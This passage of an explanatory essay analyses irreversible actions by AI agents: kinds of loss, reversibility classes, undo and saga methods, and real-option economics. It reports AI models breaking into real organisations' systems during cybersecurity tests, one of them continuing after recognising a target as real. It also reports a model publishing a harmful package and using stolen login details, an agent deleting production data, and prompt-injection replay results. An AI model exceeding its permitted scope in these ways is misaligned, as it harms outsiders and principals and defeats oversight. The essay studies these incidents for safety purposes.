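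How well a disclosure can be contained also depends on who receives it. If an agent emails a contract draft to the wrong supplier, the principal can ask that supplier to delete it and may have a confidentiality agreement to enforce. The supplier's staff will still know the price in the draft, and the principal has to trust them not to use it in the next negotiation. If the agent posts the draft on a public site, the principal does not know which readers to ask.

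The American rule on errors in orders has the same problem. A customer can cancel only if he has not benefited from what he received. Someone who orders a report by mistake can send the file back, but he has had the chance to read it, which may count as a benefit.

### Accidents

An accident here means damage that the principal did not intend, and it often falls on people with no connection to the principal or the agent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that the company's models broke into the systems of three real organisations while taking tests.

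The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, the models had internet access even though their instructions said they had none. The models found real systems and, for most of each run, treated them as part of the exercise.

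In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login details from one organisation and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers download code. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically scans new packages. Mythos 5 obtained that company's login details and used them to get further into its systems.

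PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package faster than a human reviewer usually would, but those 15 systems had already run it. If the downloads were evenly spaced, a new system ran the package every four minutes, so at least one would probably have run it even if a check had removed it after five minutes.

Such a test is scored on whether the model captured the flag. The score comes at the end of the run, after any damage to outsiders, and does not show whether there was any. The damage also went unnoticed for a long time. The earliest incidents date from April 2026, but Anthropic started looking for them on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,006 runs, identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two they reached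 had not noticed anything.

In the worst case, the only people who could repair the damage did not learn of it for about three months. They can replace the login details and remove anything the models left behind, but first they have to work out what the models touched. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it was still helping two of the organisations with repairs and trying to reach the third. It did not estimate the cost. It said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Such a review would be valuable because the description of the incidents so far is Anthropic's own.

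Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Opus 4.7's behaviour complicates this, since in all four runs it identified the system as real and carried on. But the operational failure matters for classifying steps by whether they can be undone. Breaking into a computer in a sealed test environment does no lasting harm, because the testers can delete the computer and start again. The same command does permanent damage if the environment is connected to the internet, and here neither company had noticed the connection.

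Accidents can also destroy the principal's own work. If the Tom's Hardware report about the deleted television season is accurate, editors could edit the season again as long as the original footage still exists, but not in time for the release, which was reportedly only weeks away.

### Spent resources

An agent uses up resources whenever it buys something or runs a program, and the principal usually wants it to. This is harmful when the agent uses them on the wrong thing and the principal can't get them back.

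Money is the easiest resource to replace. If an agent pays the wrong supplier 500, a refund of 500 restores the principal's position except for the time it takes to obtain. But once the payment is final, the refund depends on the supplier's cooperation. Even a party that wins in court may not get back exactly what it lost. In the *Quoine* case, B2C2 asked the trial judge to order Quoine to honour the trades. He refused because the price of bitcoin had risen so much that this would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. B2C2 still had a claim for breach of contract, but the judge left damages to be decided later.

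Even an honest refund can be inadequate if prices change. Suppose an agent mistakenly sells 100 tonnes of copper that the principal needed, for 900,000, and the price then rises by 20%. The buyer has done nothing wrong and keeps the copper. Replacing it costs 1,080,000, so the principal is 180,000 worse off although the agent sold at a fair price. If the price had fallen by 20%, the same mistake would have earned the principal 180,000. The gain or loss depends on how the copper price moved after the sale, so it is a poor basis for judging the agent.

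Computing time can't be recovered once used, but its results can survive if the program saves its progress. OpenAI reports that when some processes became stuck, the same long-running model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that part of the computing cluster. The command timed out without taking effect, and OpenAI rated the incident low in severity.

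The loss from such a command depends on when the programs last saved their work. If ten machines have each been calculating for 30 hours since the last save, and each costs $2 an hour, ending their processes wastes $600 and makes the principal wait another 30 hours for the answer. The delay may matter more than the money. Saving every hour would limit the loss to at most $20 and one hour.

Stock can be cheap to buy but impossible to replace in time. Suppose a workshop's agent sells the last spare pump for 400, which is a good price. The next day, the workshop's own pump breaks. A new one costs 450 but takes two weeks to arrive, and each day without a pump costs 1,000 in lost work. The sale appears in the accounts as a profit, but it cost the workshop about 14,000. An unneeded purchase can also be hard to undo if the goods spoil. Surplus notebooks can be kept or resold, but sandwiches ordered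 for the wrong date are worthless a day later.

Deadlines are the hardest of these resources to recover, because money cannot reverse a missed one. Someone can sometimes extend a deadline, as a client might for a late report, but a court or the body running a public tender may not be allowed to. Compensation can then cover at most the value of the lost opportunity, which is often hard to prove.

An agent can miss a deadline by doing nothing. If it forgets to cancel a subscription before the renewal date, the principal owes another year's fee. If the customer who typed 1,000 instead of 100 leaves the mistake to his agent, and the agent does nothing for a month, he may lose the right to cancel because he did not notify the seller promptly. Reviewing the agent's steps in advance would not help in either case, because there is no step to review. Someone has to keep a separate list of the dates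 by which the agent must act.

### The four kinds compared

Many steps belong to more than one of these kinds. The package that Mythos 5 published caused an accident on 15 systems and a disclosure at the security company. A purchase starts as a contract and becomes a spent resource when the agent pays, and it is usually easier to cancel before payment. The table therefore classifies losses rather than steps.

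| Kind of loss | When the harm is complete | What can still be repaired | Who has to act, and the cost | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The principal is bound on acceptance; further loss follows as the parties perform | The parties can cancel or renegotiate; a court can sometimes set the contract aside | The other party or a court; the exit cost usually rises with time | The Singapore Court of Appeal held that Quoine broke its contract by reversing 13 trades |
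| Disclosure | When an outsider reads or copies the information | The principal can replace passwords and prevent further reading; what readers know remains | The principal for passwords, the readers for everything else; cheap for a password, impossible for a private fact | OpenAI closed a public post after contestants had read and used it |
| Accident | When the damage occurs, possibly months before anyone notices | The owners can rebuild systems; they cannot make stolen data private again | Often strangers, who must first learn of the damage; they bear the cost unless someone pays them | Anthropic found breaches at three organisations, and 15 systems ran a harmful package |
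| Spent resource | When a payment is final, the stock or computing time is gone, or the deadline has passed | Money is often replaceable, goods sometimes, and time never | The recipient of a payment, or a supplier of replacements; the cost depends on prices and delay | A television season reportedly missed its release after an agent deleted the edit |

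## Finding out whether a step can be undone, and making it so

The effect of a command depends on where the agent runs it, as the break-ins during Anthropic's tests showed, so a principal can't identify irreversible steps from a list of dangerous commands. Someone has to check the step in the setting where the agent will take it. If nobody could undo the step there, the principal can often change the setting so that someone could, for example by saving a copy first.

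### Three requirements for restoring the earlier state

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for restoring exactly what was there before a step:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
- Whoever takes the step already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

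The PocketOS deletion met only one of the requirements for undoing a step, which was a full record. It did not meet the others because only Railway could restore the data from its copy, and the rental companies' customers had already turned up for their cars.

Logging a step doesn't guarantee that it can be undone. If an agent lowers a price from 45 to 40, a log entry may preserve the old price, but it doesn't give the agent permission to restore it. It also doesn't cancel the orders that customers placed at 40.

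### Five classes of step

Waghmare and Sufi sort steps into five classes by what it would take to recover from them. The examples below come from software tools they classified and tested. Git is a program that keeps the history of a project's files.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the step changes nothing | Reading rows from a database | Act alone |
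| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Saving a new version of a project in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete again, though an empty internal table may remain | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or an unknown amount of effort | Clearing the selection of changes that someone has prepared for the next Git version | Ask every time |
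| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Changing database rows with a free-form command, when nobody has saved the old values | Never act alone |

A step belongs to the class of its worst effect, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. The classes don't cover malfunctions, where a tool does something other than what the agent asked.

The details of a command can lower its class only if they match a narrow form known to be safe. A database command that starts with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data, so the first word alone doesn't justify R0.

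The principal can also lower a step's class by saving the earlier state. Before the database command in the table runs, the system would have to specify what it will save, how to restore it and how long to keep it, then confirm that the copy exists. The step would then count as R1, or return to R4 if the save failed. Waghmare and Sufi's software checks for this confirmation, but the principal has to supply the copy and the means of restoring it.

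Saving a copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. But if a change merely triggers a notification, the class depends on the change, not the notification. Suppose an agent moves a meeting and the calendar automatically notifies ten guests. The step might count as R1 because the agent can move the meeting back, even though a guest may already have cancelled her train. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

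### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools, putting 62.1% in R0 and 21.5% in R4. These are shares of tools. An agent may call a search tool a thousand times and a payment tool once, so the share of irreversible steps among those agents take may be quite different.

They drafted the labels with help from AI and do not claim that the labels were independently validated. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools himself, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools he rated, his ratings matched the draft labels for 75, were stricter for 67 and more lenient for six.

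The worst disagreement was over R1, where a wrong label would let an agent act without asking. The sample included all 31 tools labelled R1, and Sufi kept only one at that level. He moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Some of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so these numbers don't show that half the labels are mistaken. Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders would see the change. A principal can answer both questions for its own systems, and should before relying on an R1 label.

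Toolmakers' own labels contain less information. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a toolmaker can mark a tool as read-only or destructive but has no way to mark a step as compensable. Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into their own classes for 481 tools, and for 118 of them the result differed from the class the researchers had assigned.

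### Reading can also leak

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed records of earlier agent tests to see which steps their rules would have held for approval. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 of those runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of the successes to a particular action.

A simple rule that lets an agent read freely but requires approval before it writes anything would have held 18 of those 29 actions. Waghmare and Sufi's "session guard" would have held all 29. Once an agent has read data in a session, the guard treats any later step that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. Opening a web page can be such a step, because an agent that requests a web address containing a customer's name gives that name to the website's owner.

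The guard would have held eleven more attacks than the simple rule, while asking for approval only nine more times in 1,209 harmless runs (1,904 compared with 1,895). However, all eleven depend on treating web pages as a possible leak. Without that assumption, the guard would have held only 18 attacks, the same number as the simple rule. The runs came from a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody repeated them with the guard switched on, so we don't know what the agent would have done after being stopped.

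### Restoring the past over someone's new work

A principal with a good copy can still do damage by restoring it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having an agent edit a text file and then, in some trials, having someone else edit it too. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit, each on four variants of the file:

- restoring the whole saved file;
- restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit;
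- comparing the original, the agent's version and the current version, so as to remove only the agent's change.

All three methods worked when nobody else had touched the file. When someone else had changed a different paragraph, restoring the whole file erased that person's work every time. The cautious method left the problem for a human. The comparison removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits were on the same line, the comparison also left the file unchanged, while the full restore again erased the later work.

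The test covered only four variants of one file, but more trials would add little because a copy cannot contain anything written after it was made.

The same thing happened with a database when an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the researchers then undid the agent's step by deleting the table. The database looked exactly as it had at the start, but the row was gone. A test that only compared the database with its original state would have reported a perfect recovery.

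Git's usual undo command also failed in some situations. If a contributor had saved a version after the agent's, the command removed the contributor's version from the project's history instead of the agent's, although the contributor's file was still on disk. If the agent had completed a merge of two versions, the command restored the files but not the markers showing that a merge had been in progress. One of the 31 R1 labels therefore needs a condition.

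In a busy system, restoring everything can do more damage than the original mistake. Suppose an agent damages 200 customer records at nine in the morning, and the company takes 50 new orders an hour. Restoring the nine o'clock copy at three in the afternoon repairs the 200 records but deletes 300 orders. It would be better to restore only the damaged records that nobody has changed since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this selective repair on database rows. It restored the row the agent had changed when someone had edited a different row, but not when someone had edited that same row.

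Recovery can also depend on details that no agent would normally check. In the tests, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box when the researchers reopened a closed tab, but Safari didn't. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor, the kind with formatting. The researchers had to control the browsers by different methods, so the browsers may not explain the whole difference. Even so, knowing only that an agent will close a tab is clearly not enough to tell whether it can do so safely.

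### Testing a step before the agent takes it

The requirements and the recovery experiments suggest a practical test. Suppose an agent is going to correct 400 customers' addresses in a database.

1. List everything the step will change, including what happens automatically afterwards. The new addresses may redirect parcels that are already waiting to leave.
2. Find the record of the earlier state. It should contain all 400 old addresses, be somewhere the agent's command can't reach, and last longer than anyone is likely to need to notice a mistake.
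3. Find out who can write the old addresses back. If only an administrator can, and she is away until Monday, a mistake on Friday night will last all weekend.
4. Find out who will see or use the change. If the warehouse prints labels every hour, there may be less than an hour to reverse it.
5. Try the recovery on a test copy. First let someone else make a legitimate change, then undo the agent's step, and check both that the mistake has gone and that the legitimate change is still there.

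If nobody can answer one of these questions, the principal should treat the step as irreversible until somebody can. Repeating the test for every address would take too long, but one test can cover all steps of the same kind in the same setting. The test needs repeating when the setting changes, for example when the company connects the database to a new mailing system.

### Searching for a way back

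A company with hundreds of tools may want a program to do some of this work. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe one that looks for a sequence of actions to reverse a proposed step. It depends on a person first writing down how each tool's effects could be reversed. There are five possible entries:

- another tool exactly reverses the step;
- the same tool can reverse it if a stated condition holds;
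- another tool partly makes up for it, at a cost;
- the step uses up something that nobody can replace;
- the step has an effect outside the system.

The program works backwards from the latest action, looking for a way to reverse each one. An exact reversal scores *w*, a number up to 1 for the person's confidence in the entry. A conditional reversal also scores *w* if its condition holds, and zero otherwise. A partial remedy scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* stands for a cost such as a cancellation fee. The last two entries score zero. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring action, and the program blocks the step if that score is below 0.80.

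If the confidence is 0.95 and the loss is 0.10, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the step can go ahead. With a loss of 0.20, the score is 0.76 and the program blocks it. Only the lowest-scoring action in a sequence determines whether it passes, so five remedies that each score 0.855 pass as easily as one, although the principal may have to pay five fees. The program adds up losses only to choose among sequences that have already passed.

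Kang and colleagues tested the program on six language models doing simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The airline score rose by between 0.11 and 0.18 for four of the models, but the two strongest models did worse. One of those two, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in the shop.

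The program had often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted, which plausibly explains the lower scores in the shop. Irreversible steps should be examined, but since the principal may want such a step, irreversibility is a poor reason to forbid it.

The gains for the airline may not have come from the search either. No airline tool exactly reversed another, so when Kang and colleagues restricted the program to exact reversals, it blocked almost every change. One model's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full program, so refusing most changes seems to have worked about as well. The researchers did not run the proposed reversals or record which blocked steps would have done harm. The program can give a specific reason for each refusal, which a reviewer may find useful, but there is little evidence yet that it prevents damage.

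### When the user changes their mind

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, start from a different problem, in which the user changes the task while the agent is working on it. They divide actions by their effect on the world. Some actions, such as reading a file, leave it unchanged. Others, such as creating a file that the agent can delete, are reversible. A compensable action cannot be exactly reversed but has an acceptable remedy, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. An irreversible action has no acceptable remedy.

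They then prove that if a compensable action conflicts with the user's new wishes, someone has to pay for the remedy, however capable the agent is. If the action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy those wishes. Both results follow from the definitions, so they can't help anyone classify an action, but they do show that the tools and the order of steps are the places to look for savings. A better model can't make a settled payment refundable, but a different tool might, and the agent can leave the payment until last.

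Zhai and colleagues ran 1,008 simulated tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3 to test how an agent should respond to a change that contradicts something it has just done. In the travel task, for example, the agent had already sent someone the itinerary when the change came. One method went back to just before the earliest conflicting action, compensated for what came after, and carried on from there. Another undid everything and started again.

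The two methods produced work of similar quality, scoring 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, but the first discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per task and the second discarded 11.41. An agent that knew about the change from the start scored 3.79, so going back did not make up for learning about it late. The tools were simulated and already had the right class labels, so the experiment tested how to use good labels but not how to get them.

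Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate ordinary applications, treats a mistaken notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi would put either message in R4 if it went to outsiders. They disagree partly about what recovery is for. If an email gives the wrong time for a dinner, a correction is probably enough for the dinner to go ahead, but a correction achieves nothing if the email contains someone's medical records. The principal has to check the content and the recipient, which the tool's name doesn't reveal. Where nobody can check these beforehand, R4 is the safer label.

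### Undo and damage confinement

Few agent systems come with a way to reverse their steps, so a principal will often have to add one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other stored information between tasks, found a reversal method in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for undoing an agent's actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge what an agent has done than to judge its code beforehand. Their system would let the agent act, show a person the outcome, and let that person reverse it. This way of judging by results works only as well as the system can reverse what the agent did.

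Patil and colleagues gave the example of an email service with no undo function, where the user has little control over how the system stores messages. The program running the agent could save its own copy of an email before deleting it. Saving the state before every action would take a lot of storage and computing, so they suggested grouping actions and saving at checkpoints between the groups. They also suggested letting users require that a task either succeed completely or leave everything as it was.

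For actions that nobody could reverse, they proposed *damage confinement*, which means limiting how much harm the agent can do. The simplest way is to limit its permissions, for example by letting it read emails but not send them. How strict the limits should be depends on what the user can tolerate. Someone might accept a pizza going to the wrong address but not want the agent to have any access to their bank account.

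### Copies, drafts and delays

A saved copy should be kept where the agent cannot delete it, whereas PocketOS's own backups could be deleted by the agent. It also has to be kept long enough for someone to notice the error. If the accounts department usually finds errors at the end of the month, a system that keeps copies for seven days will have deleted most of the useful ones. Each copy of personal data is also another thing that could leak.

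A draft delays the irreversible part of a step. An agent can write an email, prepare a payment or build a web page without sending, paying or publishing. This protects the principal only if the agent lacks permission for the final act. The draft also has to stay private. If customers can open the folder where the agent stores its draft price list, the agent has already disclosed the prices.

Delayed sending releases messages automatically when a timer runs out, so its value depends on how often somebody checks the waiting messages. If messages arrive evenly through the day, each waits one hour, and a reviewer checks once every 24 hours, she will see about one in 24 of them, whereas a 24-hour wait would let her see them all. Railway's 48-hour hold on deleted volumes is different because the volume disappears from use immediately. The customer is likely to notice it is missing and can get it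 back, even if nobody checks a list of deletions.

A cancellation period, like withdrawal rights in contracts, helps only if somebody reviews the step before the period ends. An agent's record of a hotel booking should therefore include the cancellation deadline and the name of the person who will check the booking.

Escrow can make a payment recoverable. The buyer pays a third party, who passes the money to the seller only when an agreed condition is met. If an agent orders a machine for 8,000 and the seller never delivers it, the principal can get the 8,000 back. But if the agent can confirm delivery, it can release the money by mistake, so a person should confirm delivery instead. Escrow also can't return the seller's time. If the seller built the machine to the agent's mistaken specification, the two sides may still argue about who should pay for it.

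### One travel booking, step by step

Many tasks consist of several steps that only make sense together. A traveller who books a hotel room but can't get a flight probably no longer wants the room. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed a way to handle such tasks in databases. They called a long task a *saga* if it can be split into smaller transactions and other users' transactions can run in between. Each of the smaller transactions comes with a *compensating transaction* that undoes what it did, though this may not return the database to exactly its earlier state.

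Call the transactions *T*₁ to *T*ₙ and their compensating transactions *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. The system then guarantees that one of two things happens. Either the whole task succeeds:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

or the system completes only the first *j* transactions and compensates for them in reverse order:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

Suppose an agent is arranging a trip to a conference. It books a flight that the principal can cancel for a fee of 50 (*T*₁), then a hotel room with free cancellation (*T*₂), and finally tries to buy a non-refundable conference ticket for 250 (*T*₃). If the conference has sold out, the agent cancels the hotel (*C*₂) and then the flight (*C*₁), and the principal loses 50.

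The order matters because the principal would have lost 250 if the agent had bought the ticket first and then found no flight. The last transaction in a saga needs no compensating transaction, because the task is complete once it succeeds. A step that nobody can undo is therefore best placed last, as long as the earlier steps can be cancelled with little loss.

Cancelling the booking is different from restoring an old copy of the airline's database. Suppose the flight had 100 reservations before the agent booked, and three other people booked afterwards, making 104. The compensating transaction subtracts one, leaving 103. If it restored the old figure of 100, the airline would lose count of the three later passengers. Garcia-Molina and Salem warned of this problem in 1987, and the later experiments with files and databases ran into it too.

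A computer crash can interrupt the task halfway, so the system has to store the compensating transactions, which are themselves programs, where they will survive. Similarly, something other than the AI agent has to be able to cancel the flight if the agent stops working or its login expires. A restarted agent may also book a second hotel room if it has forgotten that it already booked one. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that someone who later finds a bad record can trace what it caused.

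The problem is harder if several agents share the work. A second agent may have booked a taxi to meet the flight, so if the flight is cancelled, the taxi should be too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that undoing one agent's steps may require coordinating with the others. It also proposes deciding in advance which actions can be compensated fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for those that can't be.

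### Disclosures and effects on outsiders

None of these undo methods can make someone forget what they have read. The main example in *GoEX* is an assistant that sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that email can't be unsent after some time has passed, so their undo function would not solve the problem they use to introduce it. Saving the email as a draft or delaying it could, because someone could then stop it before anyone receives it.

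The principal can sometimes undo the sending of a document. If the agent sends a link instead of an attachment, the principal can withdraw access before anyone opens it. A record of who has opened the link would show whether the principal withdrew access in time.

Effects on outsiders are also hard to reverse because outsiders make their own decisions. While the agent in the travel example held its seat, the airline may have told another traveller that the flight was full. He might then have bought a more expensive ticket elsewhere, and he would not get that money back when the agent cancelled. The airline's database would be correct, and the principal might never hear of him.

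*Task-State Governance* proposes an interface that shows users, before an agent's steps are rolled back, which ones the system can reverse and which effects it can't make up for. This would help someone deciding whether to cancel a trip, because a single "undo" button might lead them to think that it would unsend the emails to the hosts as well as cancel the hotel booking.

When an outside effect can't be reversed, the principal can still limit how many people it reaches. An agent that has to email 10,000 customers could write to 20 of them first and wait a day for replies. If the message gives the wrong price, only 20 people will have read it, and the agent can correct the other 9,980 messages before sending them.

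## What it is worth to wait before a step that cannot be undone

An agent that holds back 9,980 emails for a day to see how the first 20 readers respond gives up a day's orders, but the principal may find out in that time that the price in the message is wrong. Since the 1970s, economists have calculated when such a delay is worthwhile, mostly for factories, forests and oil wells. They found that an irreversible step can be worth delaying even if taking it now would be profitable on average.

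### The widget factory

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a firm that can build a widget factory for 800, which it can't get back afterwards. The factory would be ready at once and would make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for 100 today. Next year the price will either rise to 150 or fall to 50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The firm discounts future money at 10% a year, so 110 next year counts as 100 today.

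On average the firm will earn 100 a year. Those earnings, including this year's, are worth 1,100 today, so building now gains 1,100 − 800 = 300. Business schools usually teach that a firm should invest whenever this figure is positive.

But the firm could also wait a year and build only if the price rises. The factory would then be worth 1,650 for a cost of 800, a gain of 850. This happens half the time and a year from now, so today it is worth

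0.5 × 850 / 1.1 = 386.

If the price falls, the factory would be worth only 550, so the firm does not build it. Waiting is worth 86 more than building now.

Most of the advantage of waiting comes from avoiding the bad outcome. If the price falls, waiting saves the firm a loss of 250, which is worth 113.6 today after discounting and allowing for the 50% chance. The firm misses out on this year's widget but keeps its 800 for another year, so the delay costs it 27.3. The advantage of waiting is the difference, 86. It would be the same if the good price were 200 instead of 150, because the firm would build anyway if the price rose.

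The firm holds what economists call a *real option*, the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly and irreversible step now or later. Building the factory uses up that option, and Pindyck counts the lost option as a cost. The full cost is therefore 800 plus the 386 that the option was worth. That comes to 1,186, more than the 1,100 the firm would get from the factory.

Waiting is not always better. If the factory costs less than 642, the firm should build at once, because it would lose less if the price fell, and waiting would cost it more. At a cost of 800, it should also build at once if the chance of a price rise is above 88%.

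### What has to be true for waiting to pay

The example depends on three conditions. The step has to be irreversible, since a firm that could get its 800 back would build now and return the factory if the price fell. The outcome has to be uncertain, and the firm has to be able to wait and learn something in the meantime.

Waiting would be worse than building now if the firm learned nothing from it. A plan to build the factory in a year, whatever the price turned out to be, would be worth 273, compared with 300 for building today. Sometimes a firm can't wait, for example because a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one factory, or because a patent is about to expire. In that case the usual rule is correct, and the firm should build today.

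A firm protected against a price fall still has reason to wait. Pindyck supposes that the firm can hedge with a side deal that pays out if widgets get cheaper. A fairly priced deal evens out the firm's gains and losses but leaves their average at 300, so waiting is still better. By the same reasoning, an insured principal still gains from checking a contract before its agent signs it.

### Quasi-option value

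In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in one paper and Claude Henry in another made a similar argument about nature. If someone is considering clearing a forest and might later learn how valuable it is, leaving it standing has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. This extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called *quasi-option value*, comes from being able to use later information before deciding whether to take an irreversible step.

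Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, define the value of waiting using two periods, now and later. The owner of wild land chooses *d*₁, the share to develop now, and *d*₂, the further share to develop later. The best choice in their model is always to develop either everything or nothing, so *d*₁ and *d*₂ are each 0 or 1. Land developed now stays developed. The benefit now, *B*₁(*d*₁), is known. The later benefit, *B*₂(*d*₁ + *d*₂, *θ*), also depends on an unknown, *θ*, such as whether a plant growing there turns out to be useful. E[ ] is the average over all possible values of *θ*.

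If the owner leaves the land alone now and learns nothing before the second choice, the plan is worth

*V*\*(0) = *B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, *θ*)], E[*B*₂(1, *θ*)]}.

If the owner learns *θ* before the second choice, it is worth

*V̂*(0) = *B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, *θ*), *B*₂(1, *θ*)}].

The two formulas differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. An owner who learns nothing has to pick the option that is better on average. An owner who learns *θ* can pick the better option in each case, and the average of those choices can't be lower. Quasi-option value is the difference:

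*V̂*(0) − *V*\*(0) ≥ 0.

Developing the land now is worth the same with or without learning, because the owner has no second choice to make.

Fisher and Hanemann estimate the quasi-option value of preserving land in a remote part of Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. The plant comes up every year without replanting, and breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow, but only if nobody develops the land first. Using partly invented numbers, they put the expected future benefit at $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. The quasi-option value is still $0.328 billion, because preserving the land might turn out to be better. The owner should therefore develop now only if doing so brings at least $0.328 billion more in immediate benefits than preservation does.

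Even when quasi-option value is positive, the owner should develop now if the immediate benefit is large enough, although the step is irreversible and more information is coming. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, say that another economist, Freeman, confuses quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative.

There are few estimates of how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary values right, such as the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, however, reluctance to commit before learning more came to over 75% of what they would pay on average.

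### Quasi-option value and the value of information

The value of information is how much better a decision turns out on average if the decision maker learns something first. Quasi-option value is similar, but it assumes that the decision maker will wait. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that the two are distinct. Fisher and Hanemann explain that quasi-option value is always at least as large as the value of information.

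The widget factory shows the difference. The table applies the definitions to Pindyck's numbers, rounded to whole units.

| | Factory costs 800 | Factory costs 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 300 | 500 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then build | 273 | 455 |
| Wait a year, then build only if the price rises | 386 | 477 |
| Quasi-option value | 114 | 23 |
| Value of information for the whole decision | 86 | 0 |
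| Best choice | Wait | Build now |

If the factory costs 600, learning next year's price before deciding would add 23 to the value of a plan to wait. But the firm should not wait, so learning that price has no value for this decision.

The gain from acting now should be compared with the quasi-option value plus what the firm could earn by postponing the project without learning anything (Traeger 2013, *What's the Option?*). For the factory that costs 800, these two amounts are 114 and 273, which come to 386 when added before rounding. This is more than the 300 gained by building now, so the firm should wait. A principal who compared only the 114 with the 300 would wrongly build.

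Traeger also explains how quasi-option value differs from the option value used by investment economists, which measures how much the firm gains from being allowed to wait (86 for this factory). The two values are equal only in special cases, although Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that they were equivalent. The principal can reach the right decision with either value by using the matching decision rule.

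### When the project must be worth twice its cost

The price of widgets changes only once, whereas the value of a real investment may keep changing for years. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when to invest in that case. They assume that the project's value moves up and down at random by some percentage, as a share price might, and that the firm can wait as long as it likes. The firm should invest when the value reaches

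*b* / (*b* − 1) × the cost.

The number *b* depends on the interest rate *r*, the payout rate *δ* and the volatility *σ*. The payout rate is the share of the project's value that its owner earns each year, and therefore misses each year by waiting. Volatility measures how widely the value swings in a year. In Pindyck's version of the model,

*b* = 1/2 − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √{[(*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − 1/2]² + 2*r*/*σ*²}.

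With interest and payout rates of 4% and a volatility of 20%, *r* − *δ* is zero and *σ*² is 0.04. This gives

*b* = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2,

so *b*/(*b* − 1) is also 2. The firm should not spend 100 until the project is worth 200.

The threshold is sensitive to these numbers. The project needs to be worth 1.42 times its cost if volatility is 10%, and 2.76 times if it is 30%. If volatility stays at 20% but the payout rate doubles to 8%, the threshold falls to 1.39, because the firm loses more by waiting.

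This holds even if the firm is not afraid of risk. More volatility makes large gains more likely, and the firm can avoid the large losses by not investing. Pindyck uses this to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for land that might contain oil while spending less on developing it. Oil prices had become harder to predict, which raised the value of both owning the right to drill and waiting to use it.

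### Why a hidden fault is different

McDonald and Siegel's threshold, that a project be worth twice its cost, does not carry over to every irreversible step by an agent. Their firm knows what its project is worth today and is uncertain only about what it will be worth later. A principal whose agent proposes to delete a volume does not know whether the volume contains live data now, and will know no more tomorrow unless someone checks.

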